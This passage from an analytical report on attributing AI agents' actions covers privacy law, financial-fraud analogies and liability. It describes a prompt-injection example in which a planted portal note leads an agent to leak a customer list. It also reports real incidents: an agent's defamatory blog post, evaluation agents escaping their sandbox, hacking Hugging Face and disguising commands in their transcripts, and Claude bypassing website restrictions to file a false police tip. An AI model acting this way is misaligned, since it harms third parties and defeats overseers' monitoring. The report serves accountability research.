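These cases concern communications providers, and it isn't clear how the court would treat agents' logs. But they suggest that the court would be more likely to uphold a law requiring login providers to keep a table of codes and names than one requiring services to store the contents of every tool call. Split knowledge might therefore have a legal advantage in Europe as well as a practical one.

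### Erasing a record from an append-only log

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, which conflicts with a log designed so that nobody can delete anything. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, dealt with this problem for blockchains in its *Guidelines on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), published in final form in July. Its reasoning should largely apply to transparency logs.

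The EDPB generally advises keeping personal data out of the permanent record and storing it elsewhere. Mondaq's *Blockchain and GDPR*, which describes the 2025 draft, says organisations can meet erasure requests by deleting the separately stored data or destroying the encryption keys.

In the invoice case, this might work as follows:

1. The company encrypts the employee's request, int-1, with a key used only for that run, and stores it in an ordinary database.
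2. It registers a keyed hash of the encrypted record with the transparency log.
3. When it no longer needs the record, it deletes the database entry and destroys both keys.

The hash chain and Merkle tree still pass their checks because they covered only the hash. Nobody can recover the employee's request from the log, but it still shows that the company registered something at a certain time. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that this alone can reveal information.

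If the company had put the encrypted request itself in the permanent log, destroying the key would be a less reliable way to erase it. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports the guidelines' warning that the data stays unreadable only until someone breaks the encryption. A forgotten backup of the key would also undo the erasure. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain* criticizes the final version for not explaining when hashing or encryption makes data anonymous, so a company can't be sure that a leftover hash isn't covered by the GDPR.

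Key deletion also lets a dishonest company destroy evidence while appearing to protect privacy. The right to erasure has exceptions, including for data needed in legal claims, so the company could keep int-1 once the customer complained, even if the employee asked for its deletion. This exception is harder to apply when nobody has noticed the leak yet. To prevent deletions timed to hide evidence, a company could set its deletion schedule in advance and let an outside auditor hold one of the keys, though this requires trusting the auditor too.

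### Privacy for users and redress for victims

Someone who expects others to read their agent's log may decide not to ask for help with a debt, an illness or a plan to leave an employer, even though these uses are lawful. Some of the people who benefit most from agents also have the most to hide. Flanagan mentions people whose disabilities make websites hard to use. If the logs deter them from using agents, they lose help with tasks they find hard to do themselves. Powers introduced for serious crimes also tend to be extended to minor ones, which He and colleagues call function creep, so a promise that only fraud investigators will read the logs may not reassure users for long.

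The number of people a tracing system would deter is hard to estimate and probably depends on who can see the names. A user may not mind a court being able to identify them after a fraud, but may object strongly if every shop can.

The case for tracing agents rests on protecting people who never chose to use one. Customers on the leaked list did not agree to have it sent out, and a pensioner defrauded by an agent gains nothing from the fraudster's right to privacy. Chocron et al. list scams, harassment and cyberattacks among the harms malicious operators could cause with agents. He et al. argue that if nobody can ever trace an agent, its owner has immunity. They add that close monitoring is not enough, because a victim can have a perfect record of what an anonymous agent did and still have nobody to sue.

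But their own system is hard on victims, who can't discover the owner's name and must persuade an authority to trace the agent. This prevents a stalker from unmasking someone by posing as a victim, but it may leave a person who has lost £200 with no practical remedy if the police put more serious cases first. A cheap civil procedure, in which a judge could order the trace without a criminal investigation, would help such people without making owners' names public.

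As with identity checks, traceability and privacy conflict less if services ask for traceable credentials only when an agent could seriously harm someone else. He and colleagues describe options ranging from recording no identity at all to signing every message. More detailed records make more actions traceable, but they also make it easier to profile the agent. An employer can log more inside its own systems because it already knows who its staff are, but it should limit which managers can read the log.

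One proposal lets each service decide whether to demand a credential. Services may then ask for more identification than they need, because a verified customer is worth more to advertisers. Under the GDPR, a European regulator could tell a cinema to stop asking who is behind an agent buying two tickets.

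## How attackers break the chain

Tracing works best when everyone in the chain cooperates. Someone who wants to stay hidden will look for the weakest link, which may be the identity check, the credential, the records or the firms that keep them. Fraudsters have done this in financial markets for decades. Regulators' cases show how some of them were discovered, but not how many others went undetected.

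### Accounts in other people's names

The simplest method is to trade through an account in someone else's name, known as a nominee account. A person who borrows a friend's login without telling the broker doesn't appear in the CAT's customer records.

Zachary Stevenson, the Florida trader, sometimes spoofed through accounts at different brokers or in other people's names to avoid detection, according to the SEC (2024). From April 2022 to January 2024 he made $381,718 by taking positions in thinly traded shares, moving the prices with orders he never meant to execute, then closing his positions and cancelling the orders. A broker with only one of the accounts might have missed the pattern, but SEC staff uncovered the scheme using the CAT, which had the orders from all of them.

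The CAT's customer code can link one person's accounts at several brokers, but not accounts that belong to different people. The SEC didn't explain in its announcement how its staff connected the borrowed accounts to Stevenson. The staff could plausibly have started with the timing of trades, if orders in one account kept moving the price just before another account traded.

Stevenson settled without admitting or denying the findings. For four years he must give brokers a copy of the SEC's order before trading in any account, including one in a relative's name. The requirement works only if he tells the broker that he is behind the account.

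Brokers can also catch nominee accounts by monitoring the trading in them. In a December 2025 complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Artur Khachatryan made $373,885 from spoofing. When a broker restricted his account, he moved to accounts belonging to friends and their acquaintances, which the broker restricted one by one. He then allegedly opened accounts in a relative's name, with her permission, and signed her name to a statement that nobody else would trade in one of them. Two brokers shut him out again within weeks. They could do this without knowing who was trading, because the trading broke their rules.

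But a third broker, which had restricted Khachatryan's own account in December 2022, apparently didn't link him to another relative's account there. According to the complaint, he made $31,951 in that account about a year later.

### Hijacked accounts

An attacker who steals a customer's login can trade in that customer's name. The SEC (2025) alleges that between 2014 and 2021 Dmitrii Kushnarev, a Russian national, took part in a scheme involving hundreds of hacked brokerage accounts. He or his accomplices allegedly used the hacked accounts to buy shares and options at inflated prices, and he sold from accounts he held under false names. In May 2021, options bought for $15,600 through a hacked account gave one of his alleged aliases a profit of $12,680.

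An order record would name the hacked customer as the buyer. But every trade also has a seller, so investigators can check whether the same few accounts keep profiting from trades with hacked accounts. The SEC's complaint lists 18 US and 20 foreign accounts under false names, but doesn't explain how investigators tied them to Kushnarev. It describes some accomplices only as unknown, and the SEC filed it more than four years after the scheme ended.

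Japan had a much larger wave of hijackings in 2025. Jiji Press' *2 Chinese Arrested over Securities Account Hijacking* (2025) reports 9,348 fraudulent trades worth about 711 billion yen between January and October. Police made the first two arrests on 28 November.

Three weeks later, Japan's market regulator filed a criminal charge against a company and its director. The Securities and Exchange Surveillance Commission's *Filing of a Criminal Charge Regarding Market Manipulation Case Involving Unauthorized Access* (2025) describes trading on one day in March through the company's account and ten hijacked ones. The company allegedly sold 722,900 shares in its own name at an inflated price, so investigators had a real firm to pursue. The director's alleged accomplices were still "unidentified individuals".

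The SEC believes Kushnarev's scheme relied on customers' stolen or compromised passwords rather than breaking into the brokers' systems, so stronger login security is the obvious defence.

### Many traders behind one account

A firm can open a master account with a broker and divide it into sub-accounts for its traders. This is legal and often convenient, but the SEC (2011) warned that some customers divide these accounts so finely that neither the firm nor the broker knows who is trading. The CAT may not help, because it can record an organisation as the customer. In one example from the CAT NMS Plan's *Reference Database Reporting Scenarios* (2026), a broker reporting its relationship with an organisation lists only that organisation.

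One group of Russian and Ukrainian traders worked through a sub-account called Avalon, which had sub-accounts of its own. According to the exchange NYSE American, the broker closed the account in September 2010 after regulators began investigating, and by October the traders had moved to another broker, Lek Securities. Sergey Pustelnik, who brought them there, became a registered representative at Lek while hiding his controlling interest in Avalon.

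A jury found Avalon and the two people behind it liable for manipulative schemes that made more than $25 million (SEC, 2019). An appeals court upheld penalties of $7.5 million each (SEC, 2022). Investigators found the hidden owner, but the traders in the lowest sub-accounts were harder to identify. Lek failed as a safeguard, and NYSE American found that it had aided the manipulation because Avalon brought in enough business to make it profitable.

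To prevent such cases, SEC staff suggested that brokers collect and verify the names of everyone who trades through a master account. The SEC can also hold the firms between the broker and the trader responsible. For example, the SEC (2012) charged a Latvian trader with hijacking accounts on more than 150 occasions, and charged four firms that had let him trade anonymously through accounts in their names.

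Foreign intermediaries create a similar problem. *Market Watch 80* (2024), a newsletter from the UK's financial regulator, the FCA, describes a client whom a UK broker drops for suspicious trading. The client joins an overseas broker, which removes the client's name and sends the orders back to the same UK broker. The FCA identified real clients doing this, but needed help from regulators abroad.

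The newsletter suggests asking the overseas firm to give each hidden client a unique code. The UK broker could then refuse orders under a suspicious code without learning the client's identity. This seems a good compromise between privacy and control, though a refused client could get a new code by trying a different overseas firm.

### Where an agent's chain can break

Agents offer attackers similar openings, and some that have no close parallel in finance.

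| Link that fails | How | Defence | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity check | False or borrowed identity at sign-up | Later checks, and comparison of accounts that behave alike | The person using the identity |
| Credential | Stolen token or key | Short-lived tokens tied to a secret key | The thief |
| Model provider's log | Model on the attacker's own hardware | Records and access rules at the service | The instructions and the model's output |
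| Service's record | Refusal to record | Records from the parties on either side | What happened inside the service |
| Independent records | Collusion between record-keepers | An outside recorder and log | Whatever they all agree to omit |
| Connection between actions | A task split across accounts | Limits on combined activity | The common purpose |

**Identities.** Kushnarev allegedly opened accounts under false names at eleven US brokers, all of which were legally required to identify their customers. An agent provider with no such requirement would probably do worse. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), FINRA has warned that AI-generated identity documents and deepfake selfies can defeat automated checks. Borrowed identities are even harder to detect because the documents are genuine. Providers could look for accounts that share a payment card or act in coordination, but families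 and colleagues also share cards, so providers should investigate matches rather than ban the accounts automatically.

If a thief uses an employee's token, the service's log shows the employee's name. Tying the token to a secret key doesn't help if the thief controls the computer that holds the key. The login server should record which device and network address requested each token. A request from an unfamiliar device while the employee was asleep would be a reason to doubt the name in the log.

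**Self-hosted models.** Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. If an attacker does this, the model provider has no log of the agent's tool calls, and the attacker can delete or fake the local records. Requiring providers to log more would give attackers another reason to host their own models.

The agent still has to reach its target, and the target can record what arrives. If the attacker rents a server, the hosting company may be able to identify the customer, but it won't know what instructions the agent received. Many people host models themselves to protect confidential data, so services shouldn't treat self-hosting as evidence of bad intent.

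The design from Kühlewind and Birkholz can partly make up for a service that refuses to keep records. When authority passes between organisations, an auditor on either side should be able to understand the hand-off without the other side's records. If a booking agency keeps no log, for example, the user's agent could still show what it asked the agency for, and the airline could show what the agency ordered.

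This doesn't help if all three companies lie. Avalon shows the risk of relying on a record-keeper that makes money from the customer it should be checking. An outside record-keeper is safer if its income doesn't depend on any one customer, though it can still be careless or corrupt.

**Attackers can split a task across several accounts.** Suppose a company lets each outside account look up 100 of its 1,000 customers a day. One person with ten accounts could copy the whole list in a day without breaking the limit. Each lookup would look innocent and each log entry would be accurate, so the copying would be visible only in the total across all ten accounts.

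The company could apply the limit to each person instead of each account, but this requires a code that links each person's accounts. The limit would still fail if ten friends lent the person their names. If the person uses several services, giving them a different code on each one protects their privacy but also hides their combined total. A reasonable compromise would be to link accounts within a service by default and across services only during an investigation.

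### When the record names an innocent person

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks an agent by planting hostile text for it to read, can be easier than stealing a credential. Surapani and colleagues describe the attacker as the effective initiator of the resulting action, although the authority behind it belongs to the user.

In the invoice case, suppose an outsider has uploaded a note to the company's customer portal with instructions for AI agents to send the customer list to a certain address. The employee asks for a payment reminder. While looking for the customer's contact details, the reminder agent reads the note and follows the instructions. The login tokens are valid, nobody has altered the logs, and the chain correctly leads to employee-417, who has done nothing wrong.

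Better signatures wouldn't correct this. Surapani and colleagues discuss a protocol that signs each hand-off from a human to an agent and rejects actions without valid authorisation. But it doesn't prevent hijacking, and the reminder agent here had permission to send email.

They distinguish the path that authority takes from the path that information takes. Authority passed from the employee to the invoice agent and then to the reminder agent. The instruction to leak the list passed from the outsider to the portal, into the note, and then to the reminder agent. A delegation chain covers only the first path, so the company needs further records to reveal the second:

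| Extra record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Everything the agent read, with its source | It opened an outsider's note just before the customer list |
| Uploads to the portal | Which account added the note, when and from where |
| Where each value in a tool call came from | The recipient's address came from the note |
| Saved inputs, model version and settings | Whether the agent leaks the list without the note |

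The third record requires taint tracking, which means the company's software labels information by source and keeps the label as the agent uses it. The address in the note would still be labelled "outside source" when the agent put it in the email request. The same label could also prevent the leak. Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring fresh authorisation before an agent that has read untrusted content writes or sends anything. Almost every task in an accounts department involves reading something from outside, so this would be tiresome there, and the company might require it only for attachments or new recipients.

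The first record shows that the agent read the note, but not that the note caused the leak. Investigators could test this by rerunning the task in a sealed copy of the system. If the agent leaked the list in 17 of 20 runs with the note and in none of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence of hijacking, although the true leak rate without the note could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. The test may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn that version of the model.

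Hostile text can also take effect long after an agent reads it. If the agent saved the note to its memory in March and leaked the list in May, a log of the May run would show only that the agent had read its own memory. Stored memories therefore need source labels too. Hostile text can spread from one agent to another, so tracing the upload might lead to a supplier whose own agent was a victim.

A guilty employee could plant a hostile note and blame it for the leak, so the note's existence shouldn't automatically clear the employee. Investigators would also want to know who uploaded the note, who controlled the recipient's address and who gained from the list.

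In disputes like this, it seems fair to put most of the burden of proof on the company. The complaining customer should have to show only that the leak came from the company's systems. The company chose what its agent could read and what to log, so it should have to explain how the leak happened. If it kept no record of what the agent had read, it shouldn't be able to blame the employee based on the delegation chain alone. Anyone who wants to punish the employee for a deliberate leak should have to prove intent. An employee who suspects hijacking should be able to see the relevant records, because they can't otherwise point to a hostile note in the log.

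In two cases of hijacked brokerage accounts, the name on the account did not settle who should bear the loss. The Japan Times (2025) reports that ten major Japanese brokers planned to pay their customers some compensation. In an older US case, the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 20037* (2007) put the losses of the hijacked customers' brokers at $875,000 or more.

### What evidence remains

An attacker who avoids every agent log may still leave evidence elsewhere.

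Payment evidence is useful when the attacker wants money. Stolen funds have to end up in an account, and someone has to pay for servers and online services. Kushnarev allegedly also used bank accounts under false names, so tracing the payments may lead investigators to another false identity. But each new account gives a bank another chance to notice something wrong.

Network and hosting records can link attacks carried out under different names, for example if two agents run on the same rented server. They are weaker evidence of who was responsible, because many customers may share an address, and an attacker may be using someone else's hacked computer. Investigators also need to preserve these records quickly. The SEC (2022) brought one case over accounts that hackers had entered more than four years earlier, and an ordinary company might have deleted its logs by then.

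Victims can check their own records without the attacker's cooperation. In the invoice case, the leaked email contains the recipient's address and the exact file sent. A company could also compare incidents with other victims. In a case about hacked earnings announcements, the SEC put the odds at less than one in a trillion that the traders had by chance traded so often around announcements from companies whose filing agents had been hacked. A pattern like that can connect people who have hidden every direct link, but it takes many incidents to establish, so a single leaked list isn't enough.

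A service can also refuse agents that don't identify an accountable person or firm. This can prevent harm even if nobody traces the attacker, though an agent that imitates a human in an ordinary browser may get through. A service could reasonably require the same identification from humans for large transfers and bulk downloads, so that imitating a human wouldn't avoid the check.

### Would tracing catch only the honest?

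Skilled, patient attackers can largely avoid being traced by using false names and self-hosted models, while everyone else puts up with the identity checks and logging. Tracing may even encourage identity theft, because the more investigators trust a verified identity, the more useful it is to steal one.

But most people who cause harm with agents won't be skilled, patient attackers. A company that gives an agent too much access has no reason to disguise itself beforehand, and its records can show what went wrong and who needs to fix it. Some deliberate offenders are careless too. In the Japanese case, the company allegedly sold the shares under its own name.

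Tracing and monitoring also make evasion harder. Khachatryan allegedly made 72% of his profits before a broker finished restricting the first group of accounts in May 2022. After that he had to keep finding new accounts and earned much less from them. Kushnarev's dozens of false accounts allegedly helped produce $31 million in sales but only $1.5 million in net profit over about seven years, or roughly $200,000 a year. Neither case proves that the controls caused the low returns, and both men allegedly carried on for years.

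This benefit could shrink as AI makes false documents cheaper and agents take over the work of running many accounts. Each identity check would then protect services less, while honest users would still lose as much privacy and face the same inconvenience. The case for tracing is therefore strongest where carelessness is common and the possible harm is serious, as with company agents that have access to payments or customer data. It is much weaker for requiring every agent to identify its user everywhere, because the people that rule is meant to catch have the strongest reasons to get around it.

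## How tracing went in real agent incidents

Regulators have decades of evidence about traders who used other people's names to hide their identities. Public accounts of harmful AI agents are much rarer, but four have enough detail to show how the tracing went. In none of the four did a victim work out a stranger's name from the records. Each time, the tracing depended on a disclosure by whoever ran the agent or supplied its model.

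### A blog post from an agent nobody claimed

In February 2026, the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's maintainers, believed the account was an AI agent and rejected the change. The agent then looked into his past work and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of bias. The AI Incident Database's *GitHub users* page dates the incident to 11 February and lists both the operator and the model as unidentified.

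Shambaugh could see what the agent did in public, but not who ran it. Willison (2026) noticed crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile, a hint that the agent ran on OpenClaw, a free program for running agents on your own computer. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh says a reader showed him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The records showed that the agent had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the post eight hours in. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting on its own, but any OpenClaw user could have been running it.

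He asked people running OpenClaw agents to check whether this one was theirs. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone who claimed it to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This test proves control of the agent without requiring the person's name.

The operator came forward six days after the post but stayed anonymous. They wrote on the agent's blog, which suggests that they controlled the agent, though Shambaugh still calls them unverifiable. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything it did. To find the session behind the post through a model provider, Shambaugh would have had to guess which company to ask.

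GitHub probably knew more, because its terms require whoever registers an automated account to provide a valid email address and take responsibility for the account. If Shambaugh sued an unnamed defendant for defamation, a US court could order GitHub to hand over the address and its connection logs. Shambaugh also found clues to the operator's location and background, but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt. So someone willing to spend the time and money may well be able to identify the operator.

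Knowing the operator's name wouldn't settle how the post came about. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published it unprompted, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. Part of the evidence is the line "Don't stand down" in the file that set the agent's personality. The agent could edit this file, and the operator doesn't know when the line appeared. A dated record of each change and its author would show whether the agent or the operator wrote it. The agent's comments don't help, because it wrote both that its operator had deployed it and that it had deployed itself.

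### A campaign traced from the provider's side

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude, and two months later it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). People posing as a security firm had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, according to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large-scale AI-orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

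A victim of such a campaign might see intruders using its passwords and reading its files, but it normally couldn't tell that Claude was choosing the steps. Anthropic had records of the sessions and knew which accounts they came from, so it could trace the attack from the agent to its targets. That is easier than starting from a complaint, because a provider that has found a suspicious session can often read the target's name in it.

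Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic banned the accounts, notified affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies and industry partners. Some victims may have learned of the intrusion only from Anthropic's notification.

Anthropic's published account traces the activity only as far as a group, which it calls GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored. The label is useful for recognising the same people if they return, but it's Anthropic's own, and outsiders can't easily check it. Several security researchers complained that the report contained no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other companies could have compared with their own logs.

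The group label GTG-1002 was enough to ban accounts and warn targets, which were probably the most urgent tasks, but victims seeking compensation can't sue a group identified only by a label. Even real names might not have helped the victims much. In 2014, US prosecutors charged five named Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and none of them has stood trial.

### Two halves of the Hugging Face attack

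In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent attacks a practice target and proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data. Some tasks were impossible, and many agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. They got out of the test environment and onto the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face, which they expected to hold material about the test.

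No user had asked for this. At the top of the delegation chain was OpenAI's own instruction to complete a security exercise in isolation.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, illustrates how much a capable victim can learn on its own. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 events and recognised the attack as the work of an autonomous agent. It didn't know which model the agent used, or even whether the model was commercial or one the attacker had downloaded. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

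OpenAI didn't know that its agents were responsible either. OpenAI later published a technical report with this sequence:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run and decide that it needn't stop |
| 5 July | They find that someone has taken over Artifactory, an internal store of software packages |
| 7 July | Tests resume after repairs |
| 11 July | Agents first break into Hugging Face |
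| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to ExploitGym again |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacts Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly acknowledges that its models were responsible |

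On 20 July, OpenAI called Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Hugging Face had also found the outside account where the agents stored their files, and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

The two companies made the connection within a day of comparing their evidence, nine days after the first break-in and four days after Hugging Face's announcement. Nobody had designed any of the matching evidence for tracing. The agents had reused one storage account and left OpenAI's server name behind, both of which a more careful attacker would have avoided.

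OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. But according to the later report, the 19 July alert concerned OpenAI's own systems, and the company did not connect it to Hugging Face until 20 July.

The alert of 27 June is more troubling because staff traced it to the evaluation responsible and saw that its agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory, yet the run continued. When the agents' activity knocked out Artifactory a week later, the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't realize how significant the messages were. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem, but the agents soon rebuilt their message board a different way.

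It was harder to establish which agent had done what. OpenAI intended its network controls partly to prevent poor attribution of its models' traffic, but many agents shared one Artifactory credential by design. METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

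The agents invented names for themselves, and one agent became a coordinator that sent out hundreds of assignments. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, nine had received work that originated with the coordinator. No human had given it authority over the others, so a chain of delegation tokens would not have recorded these assignments, and investigators had to find them in the messages.

METR also had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. In roughly 7% of those it evaluated, agents had disguised some of their actions, so that the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. They did this because they wrongly expected the test's scoring system to check how they had found the answer. The disguised passages were small, but they show why an investigator shouldn't rely on an agent's own log alone.

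Hugging Face had independent evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, or nearly three a minute. The agents had launched the attack from someone else's poorly protected server. Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from that server and matched them to its own. It used an AI model to analyse the events in hours instead of days. It had to run an open model on its own computers because the safeguards on commercial models blocked the attack data.

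These records were less informative about the agents' motives. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

METR's account has limits too. Its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and had AI agents that they describe as often unreliable do much of the reading. They didn't examine OpenAI's own investigation, so the story of the missed alerts and the discovery on 20 July comes mostly from OpenAI, which California has since sued over the attack.

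Schneier thinks the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. If so, a wrong guess could have been dangerous during the four days when Hugging Face had announced an attack but couldn't say whose agent was behind it.

### A false tip in Philadelphia

Also in July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Fortune, 2026) and *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (The Business Times, 2026) covered the case in October. The tip was marked as spam, so the police had little reason to ask who had sent it.

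That left Anthropic, which ran the agent and also supplied its model. It didn't have to combine its records with anyone else's, and once it had found the tip, it didn't have to work out who was running the agent. Even so, it took two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable". That criticism seems fair, because a false tip in a murder case could waste detectives' time or throw suspicion on an innocent person, and it was only luck that this one was labeled as spam.

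Anthropic (2026) published its own account on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company found that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

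A signature identifying Anthropic as the agent's operator would have let the police phone the company, but only if someone had become suspicious of the tip. Anthropic would probably have caught the problem sooner with an alarm that went off whenever one of its own agents submitted a form to an outside website.

### Comparing the four cases

The times to attribution are hard to compare because they are measured from different events. Shambaugh knew about the blog post almost at once and waited six days for the operator. Anthropic's ten days on the espionage campaign began when it noticed the suspicious accounts, but the intruders had presumably started earlier. The nine days in the Hugging Face case start at the first break-in, and the two months in Philadelphia start at the tip.

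In the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases, nearly all the delay came before the company responsible realised what its agents had done outside its own systems. Better record formats would have saved little of that time. If every request from OpenAI's agents had carried OpenAI's signature, Hugging Face could have called the company on the first day. But the agents were getting around OpenAI's network controls and would probably have got around the signing software too.

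Four publicised cases can't show how often tracing succeeds, because incidents that nobody traces may never be reported as agent incidents. If Anthropic had missed the Philadelphia tip, it would have remained one more piece of spam. If the matplotlib agent had written more like a human and been active only during office hours, Shambaugh might have taken it for an angry programmer. A fraud victim whose money goes to an agent may report the fraud without realising that an agent was involved.

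The sample also leans towards organisations that keep good records and have reasons to disclose them. Anthropic and OpenAI had security teams, detailed logs and reputations to protect, and they chose much of what the public learned. Only the matplotlib operator resembles the kind of stranger most victims would face, and that operator came forward voluntarily. None of the cases tests whether a victim could identify an operator who ran a model on private hardware, stayed quiet and deleted the logs.

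| Case | What held | What failed | Time to attribution | Who was named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | GitHub's public record of the agent's activity | The link from account to person, and the history of the instruction file | Six days after the post | Nobody, though an anonymous operator came forward |
| Espionage | Anthropic's link between sessions and accounts | The public link from accounts to individuals | About ten days after Anthropic noticed | A group, under Anthropic's own label |
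| Hugging Face | The victim's logs, and the credentials and storage account that both companies recognised | Separate credentials for each agent, and OpenAI's response to early alerts | Nine days after the first break-in | OpenAI |
| Philadelphia | Anthropic's access to its own agent's records | Prompt detection, and any sign to the police of who had sent the tip | About two months after the tip | Anthropic |

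## Who answers once the chain is known

OpenAI acknowledged on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so nobody has had to trace them further. The dispute since then has been about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack and done more to prevent it, and California took that dispute to court in November. The invoice case would probably also lead to a dispute over responsibility. Its records link the leaked customer list to employee-417 in five steps, but the employee may be the person least at fault.

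### Causing, intending, supervising and paying

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, separate four meanings of "responsible". A person can be a cause of a harm, have duties that come with a role, be liable in law, or deserve moral blame. On the standard view, which they share, an AI system can be a cause, but it can't have duties, owe damages or deserve blame. Naming the reminder agent therefore can't fully answer the customer's complaint.

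They use the NESS test to decide what counts as a cause. Under this test, a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. The leak needed the employee's request, an open drive, permission to email outsiders and a model that picked the wrong file. If any one of these had been missing, the other three would not have produced the leak, so all four were causes. The test is deliberately easy to pass, and passing it doesn't make anyone liable or blameworthy. Someone who fails it usually can't be liable, although an employer that has to answer for its staff's mistakes is a partial exception.

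Suppose an outside company made the mail connector, which lets agents attach any file to an outside email without asking a human to confirm. If nobody meant to leak the list, the four parties' positions would be roughly as follows, though the law varies between countries:

| Party | Caused the leak? | Intended it? | Failed to supervise? | Legally liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User (the employee) | Yes, by asking for the reminder | No | No, unless checking the emails was part of the job | Probably not, since employers usually answer for their staff's ordinary work |
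| Deployer (the employer) | Yes, by opening the whole drive | No | Probably | Most likely |
| Tool maker (the connector's developer) | Yes, by leaving out a confirmation step | No | Perhaps, if it knew that agents were attaching the wrong files | Possibly, depending on its contract and on whether the design was careless |
| Model provider | Yes, because its model chose the file | No | Perhaps, if it had seen this error in tests and gave no warning | Possibly, but carelessness would be hard to prove |

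If the employee had deliberately worded the request so that the agent would leak the list, the causes would be the same, but the employee would deserve most of the blame. The employer would still have opened the whole drive to an agent that could email anyone. A delegation chain helps an investigator fill in the column on causes. The other columns require evidence of what people knew, what their jobs required and what they had agreed to.

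### Rules on logs, evidence and defences

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require its provider and its deployer to keep any logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

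An agent that chases invoices would not normally be high-risk, so the Act would not have required a log of the leak. Even a high-risk system's log generally doesn't have to include the delegation chain or the name of the person who gave the instruction. But logs for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in camera footage, must identify the people who checked the match. Deployers of high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the fine doesn't compensate victims.

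The EU's new product liability directive governs compensation for harm caused by defective products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for a defect even if nobody was careless. Suppose a consumer's agent deletes their family photos. If the consumer presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, Article 9 requires the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. If the manufacturer doesn't, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the software was defective. The manufacturer can try to disprove this, and the consumer still has to show that the defect destroyed the photos, though the court can presume that too in some cases.

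A manufacturer has to disclose only the evidence it has, but keeping no logs may not protect it. According to the directive's recitals, a court should also presume a defect if a product lacks logging that EU or national law requires. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a missing log could therefore lead to a fine and help a victim win damages.

The directive wouldn't do much to help the customers on the leaked list. It covers injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but a breach of privacy doesn't count by itself, so the customers would have to rely on data-protection law. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, and the employer only used the software. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that would have made fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

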